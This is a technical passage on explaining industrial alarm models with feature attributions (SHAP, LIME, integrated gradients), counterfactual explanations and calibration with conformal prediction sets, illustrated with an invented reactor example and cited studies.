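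A purchaser can't tell from the name SHAP which version they are getting. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but several of their faster calculations assume independent inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that Kernel SHAP uses independent filling by default and Tree SHAP offers both kinds. The sum check from the acceptance requirements can't distinguish them either, since both sets of attributions add up to 5.2. The requirement therefore has to specify the filling method.

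### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the complicated model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near the present case. In the procedure described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then picks a limited number of inputs, uses them to fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

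In the original version, the simple formula has a yes-or-no input for each part of the case, such as whether a word is present in a text. If the formula instead uses the reactor's readings directly and predicts the probability, fitting it very close to the present case gives slopes of 0.27 per standard deviation for temperature, −0.21 for coolant flow and 0.14 for pressure. Pressure looks about half as important as temperature here, whereas independent filling gave it less than a seventh of temperature's contribution. The slopes show how sensitive the score is to small changes from the present readings, while SHAP accounts for the whole difference from the baseline. A wide neighbourhood would give smaller slopes, because it includes regions where the probability hardly changes.

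Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no linear formula that fits if the model curves sharply even near the case. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, which would be sensible on an alarm display too. Speed also matters. In 2016, explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 altered copies took just under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining an image classifier took about ten minutes. Current hardware is faster, but explanation times still need to be measured against the two-second limit in the reactor's acceptance requirements.

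Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in an input. This takes little computation for a neural network. However, the gradient alone may not reveal even an obvious reason for an alarm. If the reactor's temperature rose to +6.0, the probability would be above 0.999 and the curve almost flat, so the gradient for temperature would be close to zero even though temperature was the main reason for the alarm.

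Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by starting at a baseline x′ and moving in a straight line to the actual case x, collecting the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The contributions again add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations regardless of the number of inputs, but the model must have usable gradients, which rules out decision trees. The gradient of the reactor's log-odds is constant, so the method gives the same contributions (3.0, 1.8 and 0.4) as SHAP with independent filling.

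The two methods can still give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, as an alarm that follows the lower of two thermometers would. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their readings are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the input that reads 1, since only that input limits the output. The Shapley value attributes half to each input, since raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

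### Choices that change the display

The designer makes several more decisions after choosing a method. Here are four displays of the same invented alarm. Those that use SHAP all use independent filling.

| Method, scale and baseline | Temperature | Flow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, log-odds, training average | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| SHAP, probability, training average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
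| Integrated gradients, probability, training average | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| SHAP, log-odds, readings one hour earlier | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The inputs rank in a different order in the last row, which uses the reactor's state an hour earlier as the baseline. We assume the reactor was already running hot then, with temperature at +1.8, pressure at +0.5 and coolant flow at its average. The log-odds were −0.9, too low for an alarm. Almost all of the rise in log-odds since then comes from the flow, so the operator would look at the pump first. A baseline from ten minutes ago might hide the flow's contribution again if the flow had already dropped by then.

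The baseline should therefore match the comparison the operator needs to make, and the display should state it, for example as "compared with an hour ago" or "compared with an average day". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that a relevant input can become less relevant or even irrelevant under another baseline. For neural networks in general, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the score is near zero, so that the contributions explain nearly the whole output.

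On the log-odds scale, the contributions of the reactor's inputs add up without interacting, but few operators will know that a contribution of 3.0 multiplies the odds by about 20. Probabilities are more familiar, but on that scale the effect of one input depends on the others. Raising the temperature from its average to +2.0 adds 25 percentage points if pressure and flow are average, and 63 if they have their present values. SHAP condenses this range into a single value of 45 points. A ranked list with words such as "strong" and "slight" might serve an operator better than either scale, as long as the numbers remain available on request.

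The number of inputs displayed matters most when some count against the alarm. A list of the three largest contributions may leave out a dozen small ones that together count against it. Operators have to separate true alarms from false ones, so the display should show the strongest evidence against the alarm and add one bar for the combined contribution of all omitted inputs.

Grouping can change the ranking. If the reactor had two thermometers with identical readings, each with half of the original weight, each would get 1.5, and coolant flow would move to the top with 1.8. If the model instead took ten one-minute temperature readings, all at +2.0 and with equal weights, each would get 0.3 and rank below pressure. The temperature contributions would still total 3.0, but the operator would have to add them up. Sensors that measure the same thing, and successive readings from one sensor, belong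 in a single bar. With conditional or strongly interacting inputs, it is cleaner to treat the group as one player, because the sum of the separate contributions can differ from the group's contribution.

### Disagreement and instability

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model does. One way to test this is to replace the top-ranked input and check whether the score drops as much as the attribution implies. This works perfectly for the reactor formula, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a neural network's score may drop only because the altered case is unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could tell whether a poor result came from the attribution method, the model or an unnatural test case.

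Without such a test, it is hard to know what to do when methods disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into this in their daily work and had no principled way to resolve it. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

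*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare operators some confusion, although two explainers can agree and both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that it is usually impossible to say which method is correct until someone fixes the assumptions. They trace the differences to five choices, including the filling method, the baseline and how the software alters the case, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A plant's supplier should therefore state these choices in the contract and run a second method on stored alarms. Where the two methods rank different inputs first, an engineer should be able to say which difference in assumptions is responsible.

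LIME draws its altered copies at random, so an operator could open the same alarm twice and see different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Methods that sample orders or groups of inputs for SHAP have the same weakness. When the software samples orders at random, the variance is inversely proportional to the number sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. A fixed random seed makes the display repeatable but does not reduce the error.

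A tiny change in the readings can also alter an attribution. Sarpong and Commey formally state that an attribution should never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They report that raw gradients fail this requirement in practice, which led researchers to average gradients over slightly noisy copies of the case. One can test an attribution method by shifting each reading in stored alarms by the known error of its instrument and recalculating. In the reactor, an error of 0.1 standard deviations in temperature changes its contribution by 0.15 but doesn't change the ranking. If the ranking changes but the score doesn't, the explanation is at fault. If both change sharply, the model itself may be unstable, which is a more serious problem for the supplier to fix.

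### Manipulation and formal limits

Sarpong and Commey describe it as well documented that deliberate manipulation can also produce arbitrary attributions while hardly changing the prediction. A dishonest supplier could exploit SHAP's independent filling of missing readings by adding a second formula to a reactor model. This formula would ignore temperature and take over only when temperature and pressure don't fit together. It would almost never run in the plant, so every accuracy test would come out the same. But SHAP would create many such mismatches when filling in readings, so its contributions would partly describe the second formula.

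Such a supplier might want the model to appear to rely on the instruments that the plant's engineers consider important. A purchaser can make such a deception harder by recalculating the attributions with other software and another filling method, and by checking across recorded cases whether the score changes with the top-ranked input. A large mismatch needs an explanation before the plant accepts the model, but it does not prove dishonesty, because correlated inputs can also produce one.

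Feature attribution has limits even when everybody is honest. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. One limit is that an input's contribution doesn't show how the score would change if the input changed. Imagine two models in which temperature acts separately from the other inputs and contributes 3.0 to the log-odds at a reading of +2.0. In the first model, the log-odds rise steadily with temperature. In the second, they rise by 4.0 up to a temperature of +1.5, then fall by 1.0 between +1.5 and +2.0. SHAP and integrated gradients, both starting from an average temperature, give 3.0 for both models. Yet cooling the reactor slightly would lower the score in the first model and raise it in the second. To learn the effect of a change, an operator needs a method that recalculates the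 score with the changed input.

### A contribution is not a cause

The copper and pulp operators who took an important input for a cause inferred more from the list than the method shows. Sarpong and Commey write that most attributions measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and that hold even less often.

Researchers make this mistake too. In *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a model built for an Australian hospital that predicts, two to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the ward's existing alert. For each patient, it displays the ten inputs with the largest Shapley contributions. In one example, a low breathing rate topped the list, which also included oxygen saturation, supplementary oxygen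 and low blood pressure. They write that a clinician would learn from this that the risk was respiratory failure, of the kind caused by excess opiates.

The contributions don't establish that, though a doctor could reasonably think it. The model learned to use vital signs to predict an alert that goes off when they leave their normal range, so a low breathing rate will rank high whatever lowered it. The display shows the doctor which readings to look at, but the doctor needs the drug chart to find out whether a drug is the cause.

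*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* mentions using causal knowledge in the calculation as an interesting alternative. A plant suits this approach better than most settings because its engineers already know that a pump drives the flow and the flow cools the reactor. They would still have to write that knowledge down and defend it, and any error in it would carry over to every explanation. A simpler remedy is to label the display "readings that raised the score" and list causes from the plant's own fault analysis under a separate heading, "possible causes to check".

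Researchers publish explanations far more often than they test them in use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 reported some form of explainability, but only three evaluated the model prospectively, on patients who came in after the study began. The reviewers judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how they analysed their data.

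### Text written from attributions

A language model can turn a chart of feature attributions into a written explanation. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, do this for a heart monitor that classifies single beats from 40 measurements. For each beat, the software ranks the measurements by the size of their SHAP contributions and puts the top ones into a prompt, with their values, the directions of their contributions, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. The language model then writes a short report with the decision, its main drivers, a clinical interpretation and a caution.

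Text can put the units, the direction and the reading into one sentence that a nurse or operator can read without training in SHAP. The risk is that the language model may add claims that go beyond the evidence. Its prompt included instructions to use only the evidence provided and to add no unsupported diagnosis. In the paper's example, the classifier labeled the signal only as an "anomaly", with 92% confidence. In its report, the language model called the wide heartbeat signal and the inverted wave after it strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, a specific kind of extra beat. A cardiologist may well agree, but this diagnosis came from the language model's general knowledge, so the classifier's 92% confidence does not apply to it.

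A report on the reactor could misrepresent the numbers in less visible ways. "The reactor is overheating because the coolant pump is failing" states a probability as fact, treats a contribution to the score as a cause, and names a part that the model has no data on. A report could also reverse a sign, omit the evidence against the alarm or compare the readings with the wrong baseline. Software can check that every number and input name in the text matches the attribution, but unsupported causal claims are harder to catch. For three readings, a fixed template is safer: "Overheating risk 0.77. Compared with an average day, high temperature raised the score most, followed by low coolant flow." The template needs no language model and gives the same wording every time.

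Khalid and colleagues asked 12 practising cardiologists to read a set of these reports and rate five statements. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, ten found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 61.5% to 99.8% for trust and from 42.8% to 94.5% for comfort. The survey is decent evidence that cardiologists can read such reports and tend to like them.

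The survey can't show that the reports lead to better decisions, because nobody had to make a decision. The cardiologists did not rate the same predictions without the text, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the language model added anything to the chart. The survey also didn't test whether trust rose only when the prediction was right. A fluent report that makes people trust a false alarm as much as a true one would score just as well on all five statements. The paper calls the survey formative feedback, not clinical validation. A plant or hospital that wants to use such text should include wrong predictions in its trials and count how often people still follow them.

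## Showing what would have kept the alarm silent: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the model's output. The usual example is a bank telling a loan applicant that it refused them on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them on £45,000. For an alarm, the explanation gives readings that would have kept it silent. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, operators can rarely act on feature attributions. It usually isn't safe to treat a counterfactual as advice either, even though it seems to tell operators what to change.

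### The nearest silent case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions. They keep the model f fixed and look for an input x′ that gives a chosen output y′ and lies as close as possible to the actual input x:

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The software starts from random values of x′, adjusts them step by step to reduce the total, and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

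Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by adding up the absolute changes in the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, whereas straight-line distance, which squares the changes, tends to spread them over all the inputs.

In the invented reactor case, the log-odds have to fall by 1.2, to 0, for the alarm to stay silent. The readings are already in standard deviations, so they need no further scaling. If only one reading changes, it has to change by 1.2 divided by its weight in the formula. The shortest combined change moves every reading in proportion to its weight.

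| What changes | Temperature | Pressure | Coolant flow | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coolant flow only | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pressure only | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| All three | −0.42 | −0.22 | +0.33 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The nearest silent case is the one with a lower temperature if distance is the sum of changes, but the one in which all three readings differ if it is straight-line distance. Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025) chose straight-line distance for security models of connected devices in *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, but they suggest the sum of changes for anyone who wants fewer inputs to change. The sum of changes is probably the better choice for an alarm, since an operator can picture one different reading more easily than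 three slightly different ones.

### Only one of the three readings has a valve

Neither distance takes account of what an operator can do. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, use a longer formula, which in outline is:

minimise error + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × number of changes + λ₃ × implausibility + λ₄ × (1 − diversity)

The error term measures how far the output is from the desired one. Implausibility is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest cases in the data, and diversity measures how much several counterfactuals for the same case differ. The designer sets the weights and can also fix some inputs, limit others to a range, or let an input move in only one direction, as a person's age does.

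The reactor shows why fixed inputs matter. Feature attribution put temperature first, and the smallest single change is also in temperature, because temperature has the largest weight. But the operator cannot set the temperature directly. It depends on the reaction and the cooling, and the pressure largely follows it. Of the three readings, only coolant flow has a valve. With temperature and pressure fixed, the only answer is a flow 1.0 standard deviation higher. If the average flow is 200 litres per minute and the standard deviation is 20 (again invented), the screen could read: "The alarm would have stayed silent at a coolant flow of 190 litres per minute instead of 170, with the other readings unchanged."

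The search may find no counterfactual when an input is fixed or limited. If the pump could raise the flow by only 0.7, no permitted change would have silenced the alarm. The screen should show this so the operator knows that more cooling water alone won't bring the score below the threshold at the present temperature and pressure.

The search is also limited to the model's inputs. Cutting the feed is the emergency action in the reactor's acceptance requirements, but the feed rate isn't in the formula, so no counterfactual for this model will include it.

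### Five kinds of counterfactual

The statement "With normal coolant flow, the alarm would have been silent" is ambiguous. It might hold only if everything else stays the same, or it might hold whatever else changes. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) listed nine desirable properties of an explanation method, worked out which are compatible, and identified five types of counterfactual.

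A simpler invented alarm shows the differences. It uses three readings, temperature, flow and pressure, each of which can be low, normal or high. It sounds if the pressure is high, or if the temperature is high and the flow is low. It is sounding now because the temperature is high and the flow is low, while the pressure is normal.

| Type | What it names | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every alarm has | None, since high pressure can raise an alarm by itself |
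| Local necessary reason | Present values whose replacement by any others would silence this alarm | Low flow, or high temperature |
| Global sufficient reason | Values with which no alarm ever sounds | Normal flow and normal pressure |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only values that differ from the present ones | Normal flow and low pressure |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that silence this alarm if the rest stays the same | Normal flow |

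Nearly all existing methods, including every one that minimises a distance, give credulous sufficient reasons, the weakest of the five. Normal flow would silence the present alarm, but not if the pressure rose to high in the meantime, which could easily happen in a plant upset.

Designers can't simply demand something stronger because, as Amgoud and Cooper prove, no method can find an answer for every case if the answer must consist of new values and hold whatever the other readings are. Where necessary reasons exist, they consider these better suited to people because they are shorter. For example, "low flow" covers both normal and high flow as alternatives. This argument draws on research into the explanations people prefer, so operators may see it differently.

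### Silencing the alarm without removing the hazard

Suppose the reactor operator treats the counterfactual as an instruction and raises the flow to 190 litres per minute. The flow gauge responds within seconds, the log-odds drop to 0 and the alarm stops, but the temperature is still at +2.0. If the cooling surfaces are clean, the reactor will probably start to cool. If they are thick with scale, the added water will carry away little extra heat. The model gives the same score in both cases because scale is not among its inputs.

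A second problem, even when the cooling works, is that the model still puts the risk of overheating at 0.5 when the log-odds are 0. The threshold determines when to interrupt a person, and nobody chose it as a safe operating point. To bring the predicted risk down to 5%, the flow would have to rise by about 3.5 standard deviations instead of 1.0. A designer who wants to show how far the reactor is from safety should therefore have the search target a risk level that the plant's engineers accept.

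König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between changing a model's prediction and changing the condition it predicts. They imagine a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. A counterfactual might suggest having fewer symptoms, which a visitor could achieve with cough drops and so be let in while still infected. Similarly, paracetamol can lower a ward patient's fever, and perhaps their sepsis score, without treating the infection.

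They then tested how often this happens, using four artificial or partly artificial datasets in which they knew the true causes. In three of them, it was possible to change the prediction with little effort and without changing the real condition. Following the counterfactuals there almost always produced the desired prediction but almost never improved the condition. For a model that predicted programming skill, the counterfactuals only involved polishing the applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by adding more entries. König and colleagues' method instead recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes more effort but makes the applicant better at the job.

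The fourth dataset contained only true causes of the outcome, so nobody could change the prediction through inputs that don't affect the outcome. A method that accounted for the causal links between inputs, but aimed only to reach the model's threshold of 0.5, improved the real condition in about half of the cases. This matches the reactor, where a score at the threshold leaves a predicted risk of one half.

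### What a causal model would have to supply

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and treats the inputs as independent of one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can mislead when one input affects another. Suppose a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. For an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, the counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, the applicant needs a salary of only $85,000 rather than $100,000, because the raise also increases their savings to $28,000. In other cases, a side effect cancels the benefit of the change. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the predicted case only if those inputs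 don't affect the others.

Coolant flow does affect the other inputs. Suppose tests on the reactor have shown that one standard deviation of extra flow lowers the temperature by 0.5 and the pressure by 0.4 within ten minutes, if the reaction continues at the same rate. The extra flow then changes the log-odds by −1.2 − 0.75 − 0.32, or −2.27 in total. A rise in flow of 0.53 would silence the alarm by the end of the ten minutes, which is about half the rise in the counterfactual. But the reaction may be speeding up. If it would have raised the temperature by another 0.8, the extra flow has to lower the log-odds by 2.4, which takes a rise of 1.06. The operator has to allow for such changes, which the counterfactual leaves out because it describes only the moment the alarm went off.

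These effects can't be inferred directly from the training data. The attribution example assumed that coolant flow varied independently of temperature. This is probably because an automatic controller opened the valve whenever the reaction gave off more heat, so the two effects cancelled out in the records even though cooling water does lower the temperature.

Before anyone could read a counterfactual as advice, a causal model of the process would have to supply at least the following:

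- **What the operator can set.** Karimi and colleagues separate inputs that a person can change directly from those that change only as a consequence and those that can't change at all. In the reactor, temperature is of the middle kind.
- **Side effects and delays.** The model needs the effect of each action on every other reading, and the time it takes.
- **The response of the automatic controls.** If the operator opens a bypass to add water, the controller may close the main valve to compensate. If the operator switches the controller to manual first, the extra flow stays.
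- **The effect on the hazard itself.** The model has to predict whether the reactor will overheat, separately from whether the alarm will sound.
- **The present state of the equipment.** A worn pump or scaled surfaces can make the usual effect too optimistic today.

Few organisations have all of that. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee an action will work unless they know the true equations. They offer two ways to find an action that will probably work. One averages over the equations consistent with the data, and the other estimates the average effect of the action on similar cases. König and colleagues think it is impossible to guide action without any causal knowledge, and note that complete causal models are rarely available.

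A chemical plant is better placed than a bank to turn counterfactuals into advice, since its engineers often have heat balances and a simulator. But if the simulator is good enough for that, the plant could use it to compare the real options directly, including cutting the feed, and the classifier's counterfactuals would add little. Until a plant has such a simulator, the advice should come from the emergency procedure, and the counterfactual needs a label such as "what the alarm depended on".

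### Checking an instrument

The assumption of independent inputs is right for one question, whether a faulty gauge caused the alarm. When a gauge fails, its reading changes but nothing else in the plant does. Wachter and colleagues mention this use of counterfactuals for personal data, where they can show someone which entries to check for mistakes.

For the reactor, the single changes show how wrong each instrument would have to be to cause the alarm by itself. The thermometer would have to read 0.8 standard deviations too high, the flow gauge 1.0 too low or the pressure gauge 1.5 too high. If the thermometer's known error is 0.1, normal measurement error can't explain the alarm, but a broken thermometer still could. The operator can rule that out by checking the second thermometer. Using counterfactuals this way helps the operator find out whether the alarm is real, which is the first thing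 they want to know, without advising them on how to run the plant. This seems to be the safest use of counterfactuals during an alarm. Temperature should not be a fixed input when they are used for this purpose.

### Too many answers, impossible readings and a deadline

A search can find several different counterfactuals for the same alarm. Wachter and colleagues start theirs from different random values and suggest offering the results as a set. Lambert (2025), in slides from the German Aerospace Center, presents a population of counterfactuals for an anomaly detector, ranging from the closest to the original readings to a compromise between closeness and a low anomaly score. An engineer can browse through such a population, but it is too much for an operator who has five minutes. Evangelatos and colleagues also criticise many existing methods for giving different answers in different runs.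 An alarm display could avoid both problems by always showing one counterfactual per instrument, in a fixed order, with only that instrument's reading changed.

Some counterfactuals describe cases that can't exist. Wachter and colleagues tested their search on a model that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1. When the search used plain straight-line distance to measure how close two cases were, it returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the inputs brought the grades back to normal, and they kept race at 0 or 1 by running the search once for each value.

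Limits on single inputs don't rule out impossible combinations. A pressure of −1.0 is ordinary on its own, but pressure correlates with temperature. At the reactor's present temperature, one would expect a pressure of +1.8, and −1.0 is below that by more than six times the usual scatter. The counterfactual with a temperature of +1.2 and the present pressure is much more believable. A plausibility term would favour it if the distance measure accounts for the correlation.

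Retraining can make a counterfactual obsolete. König and colleagues found that other models, fitted to the same data with similar accuracy, were unlikely to accept people who had followed the first model's counterfactuals. In the reactor, suppose retraining changes the weight of temperature from 1.5 to 1.6. The log-odds rise to 1.4, and a flow increase of 1.0 leaves them at 0.2, so the alarm keeps sounding until the increase reaches 1.17. A plant should therefore never copy numbers from a counterfactual into its procedures, and the log should record which version of the model produced each counterfactual.

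Computing time is another problem. Each counterfactual for the reactor takes one division, but finding one for a neural network takes a search with many steps, possibly from several starting points. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) warns that the number of combinations can grow very rapidly if the software tries them all. Amgoud and Cooper show that finding a nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for models written as logical formulas, so no known method is fast in every case, although quick methods exist for some models, such as decision trees.

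Holding some inputs fixed makes the search for a counterfactual much smaller. Trying 50 values for each adjustable input takes 50 runs of the model with one input, 2,500 with two and almost 98 quadrillion with ten. If a faster, approximate search runs out of time, the display has to show that no counterfactual was found in time, not that none exists, because the operator would learn something about the alarm only in the second case.

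### What was expected here

The dashboard at the Boxberg power plant compares a signal's actual trend with its expected trend. Its designers also class this comparison as a counterfactual explanation, but the expected trend is only the model's estimate of what the signal would normally look like under the present conditions. The software runs the model once to get this estimate, without a search, and need not check whether the alarm would have stayed silent if the signal had followed the expected trend.

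In the reactor, the expected pressure and the counterfactual pressure lie on opposite sides of the actual pressure, which is +0.5. Given the temperature, the expected pressure is +1.8, so the operator might suspect a leak or a faulty gauge. The counterfactual pressure, which would have kept the alarm silent, is −1.0. An operator who assumed the expected pressure was safe would be wrong, because at that pressure the log-odds would have been 2.24 and the predicted risk 0.90 instead of 0.77.

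The two are closer when the alarm comes from an anomaly detector, which scores how far the signals are from normal. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies a real counterfactual search to such a detector and plots the result over the actual signals, showing only the most important ones. In one industrial example, a signal had gone flat while another that normally moved with it kept changing. Someone with some knowledge of the machine could easily conclude that the first signal's sensor had broken. *PUPAE* (2024) goes further and names the normal pattern that the anomaly would match after an edit. For instance, it might show that the data would look like a particular Monday without the spike at the beginning. An operator can then look up what the plant was doing that day.

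*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) presents counterfactual displays designed for pulp and paper operators. In the earlier EXPLAIN study, other pulp and paper operators had mistaken precision bands for process limits. Operators could easily misread an expected trend line in the same way. A label such as "typical for these conditions" would make it clearer that the line is neither a target nor the point at which the alarm would have stayed silent.

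## Showing how sure the model is: calibration, prediction sets and ensembles

For the reactor operator, a risk of 0.77 means a 23% chance that the alarm is false. Some of this uncertainty may arise because the model's three readings leave out things that matter, such as scale on the cooling surfaces. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more records from the same instruments would not reduce it. The model may also have had few similar cases to learn from, for instance if the plant seldom starts up. More data would reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

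*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* criticises most clinical systems for merging aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into one confidence score, because the two call for different actions. Doctors have to manage the risk from natural variation (aleatoric), but if the model lacks knowledge (epistemic), they can collect more data, ask an expert or decide without the model. In the control room, an operator facing aleatoric uncertainty should check something the model doesn't measure, such as the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor, while one facing epistemic uncertainty should give the model's score less weight.

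### Whether 0.77 means 77%

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if events occur about as often as the probabilities it assigns to them. To check this, an engineer takes stored cases not used in training, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out to be events. The results form a reliability table. In this invented example, two plants use the same reactor model, but 10% of cases at the first plant lead to overheating and only 1% at the second.

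| Model's risk | Average risk | First plant: events | Second plant: events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.03 | 24 of 850 (3%) | 24 of 9,110 (0.3%) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 490 (3%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 230 (9%) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 130 (15%) |
| Above 0.8 | 0.90 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

At the first plant the risks are about right. At the second they are far too high, although the model separates events from harmless cases exactly as well as before. The harmless cases are simply more numerous, as in the base-rate calculation. If the event rate is the only difference between the plants, one subtraction corrects the error:

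correction = ln[(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.10 / 0.90)] = −2.4

Subtracting 2.4 from the present case's log-odds of 1.2 gives −1.2, so its risk at the second plant should be 0.23 instead of 0.77. If the instruments or the maintenance also differ, the subtraction isn't enough and the second plant has to collect its own cases.

The share of alerts that are true depends on the event rate. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, found that 96% of a sepsis model's alerts were true in a test set where half the patients had sepsis, compared with 70% in a set with the 7.2% sepsis rate found in their data.

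Suppliers often condense a reliability table into one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases. At the second plant the error is only about 0.06, because nine cases in ten have low scores and small gaps. A purchaser should therefore ask for the table's rows above the alarm threshold.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and engineers usually correct this after training by fitting an adjustment to held-out cases. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tried five such methods on a skin-cancer classifier with a calibration error of 0.11. The best result lowered the error to 0.05 and the worst showed no improvement, but 50 test images are too few to rank the methods.

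### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a prediction set, the list of outcomes that the method can't exclude at a chosen error rate. It works with any model, calibrated or not. The common version is split conformal prediction.

1. Set aside n cases with known outcomes that the model has not been trained on. Suppose the reactor's engineers have 99 past upsets.
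2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the limit, which is the k-th smallest score, where k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. With an error rate of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100, or 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80.
4. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible outcome and keep those at or below the limit.

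Here, "event" scores 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 and "no event" scores 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. Both scores are below 0.80, so both outcomes stay in the set, and the display must show the operator that neither can be excluded. The set would contain "event" alone only if the risk exceeded 0.80.

The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method assumes nothing about the model, but a poor model produces sets that exclude very little.

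An operator could easily read "neither can be excluded" as fifty-fifty, even when the risk is 77%. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more credible. For an alarm with only two outcomes, a well-calibrated probability therefore gives the operator more information. Prediction sets are more useful for finding the fault. A diagnostic model that keeps "worn pump" and "half-closed valve" in the set but drops "blocked pipe" saves the field operator a trip.

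### Coverage for the events themselves

The 90% is an average over all cases, and most cases are harmless. Suppose the engineers calibrate on the first plant's 1,000 ordinary cases instead of on upsets. The limit is then the 901st smallest score, which the table puts just under 0.40. The sets contain the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended. But "event" now stays in the set only if its risk is above 0.60, and just 38 of the 100 events scored that high. The method has excluded the true outcome in at least 62 of the 100 cases that ended in overheating. (With a limit below 0.5, some sets are also empty, which the display should show as undecided.)

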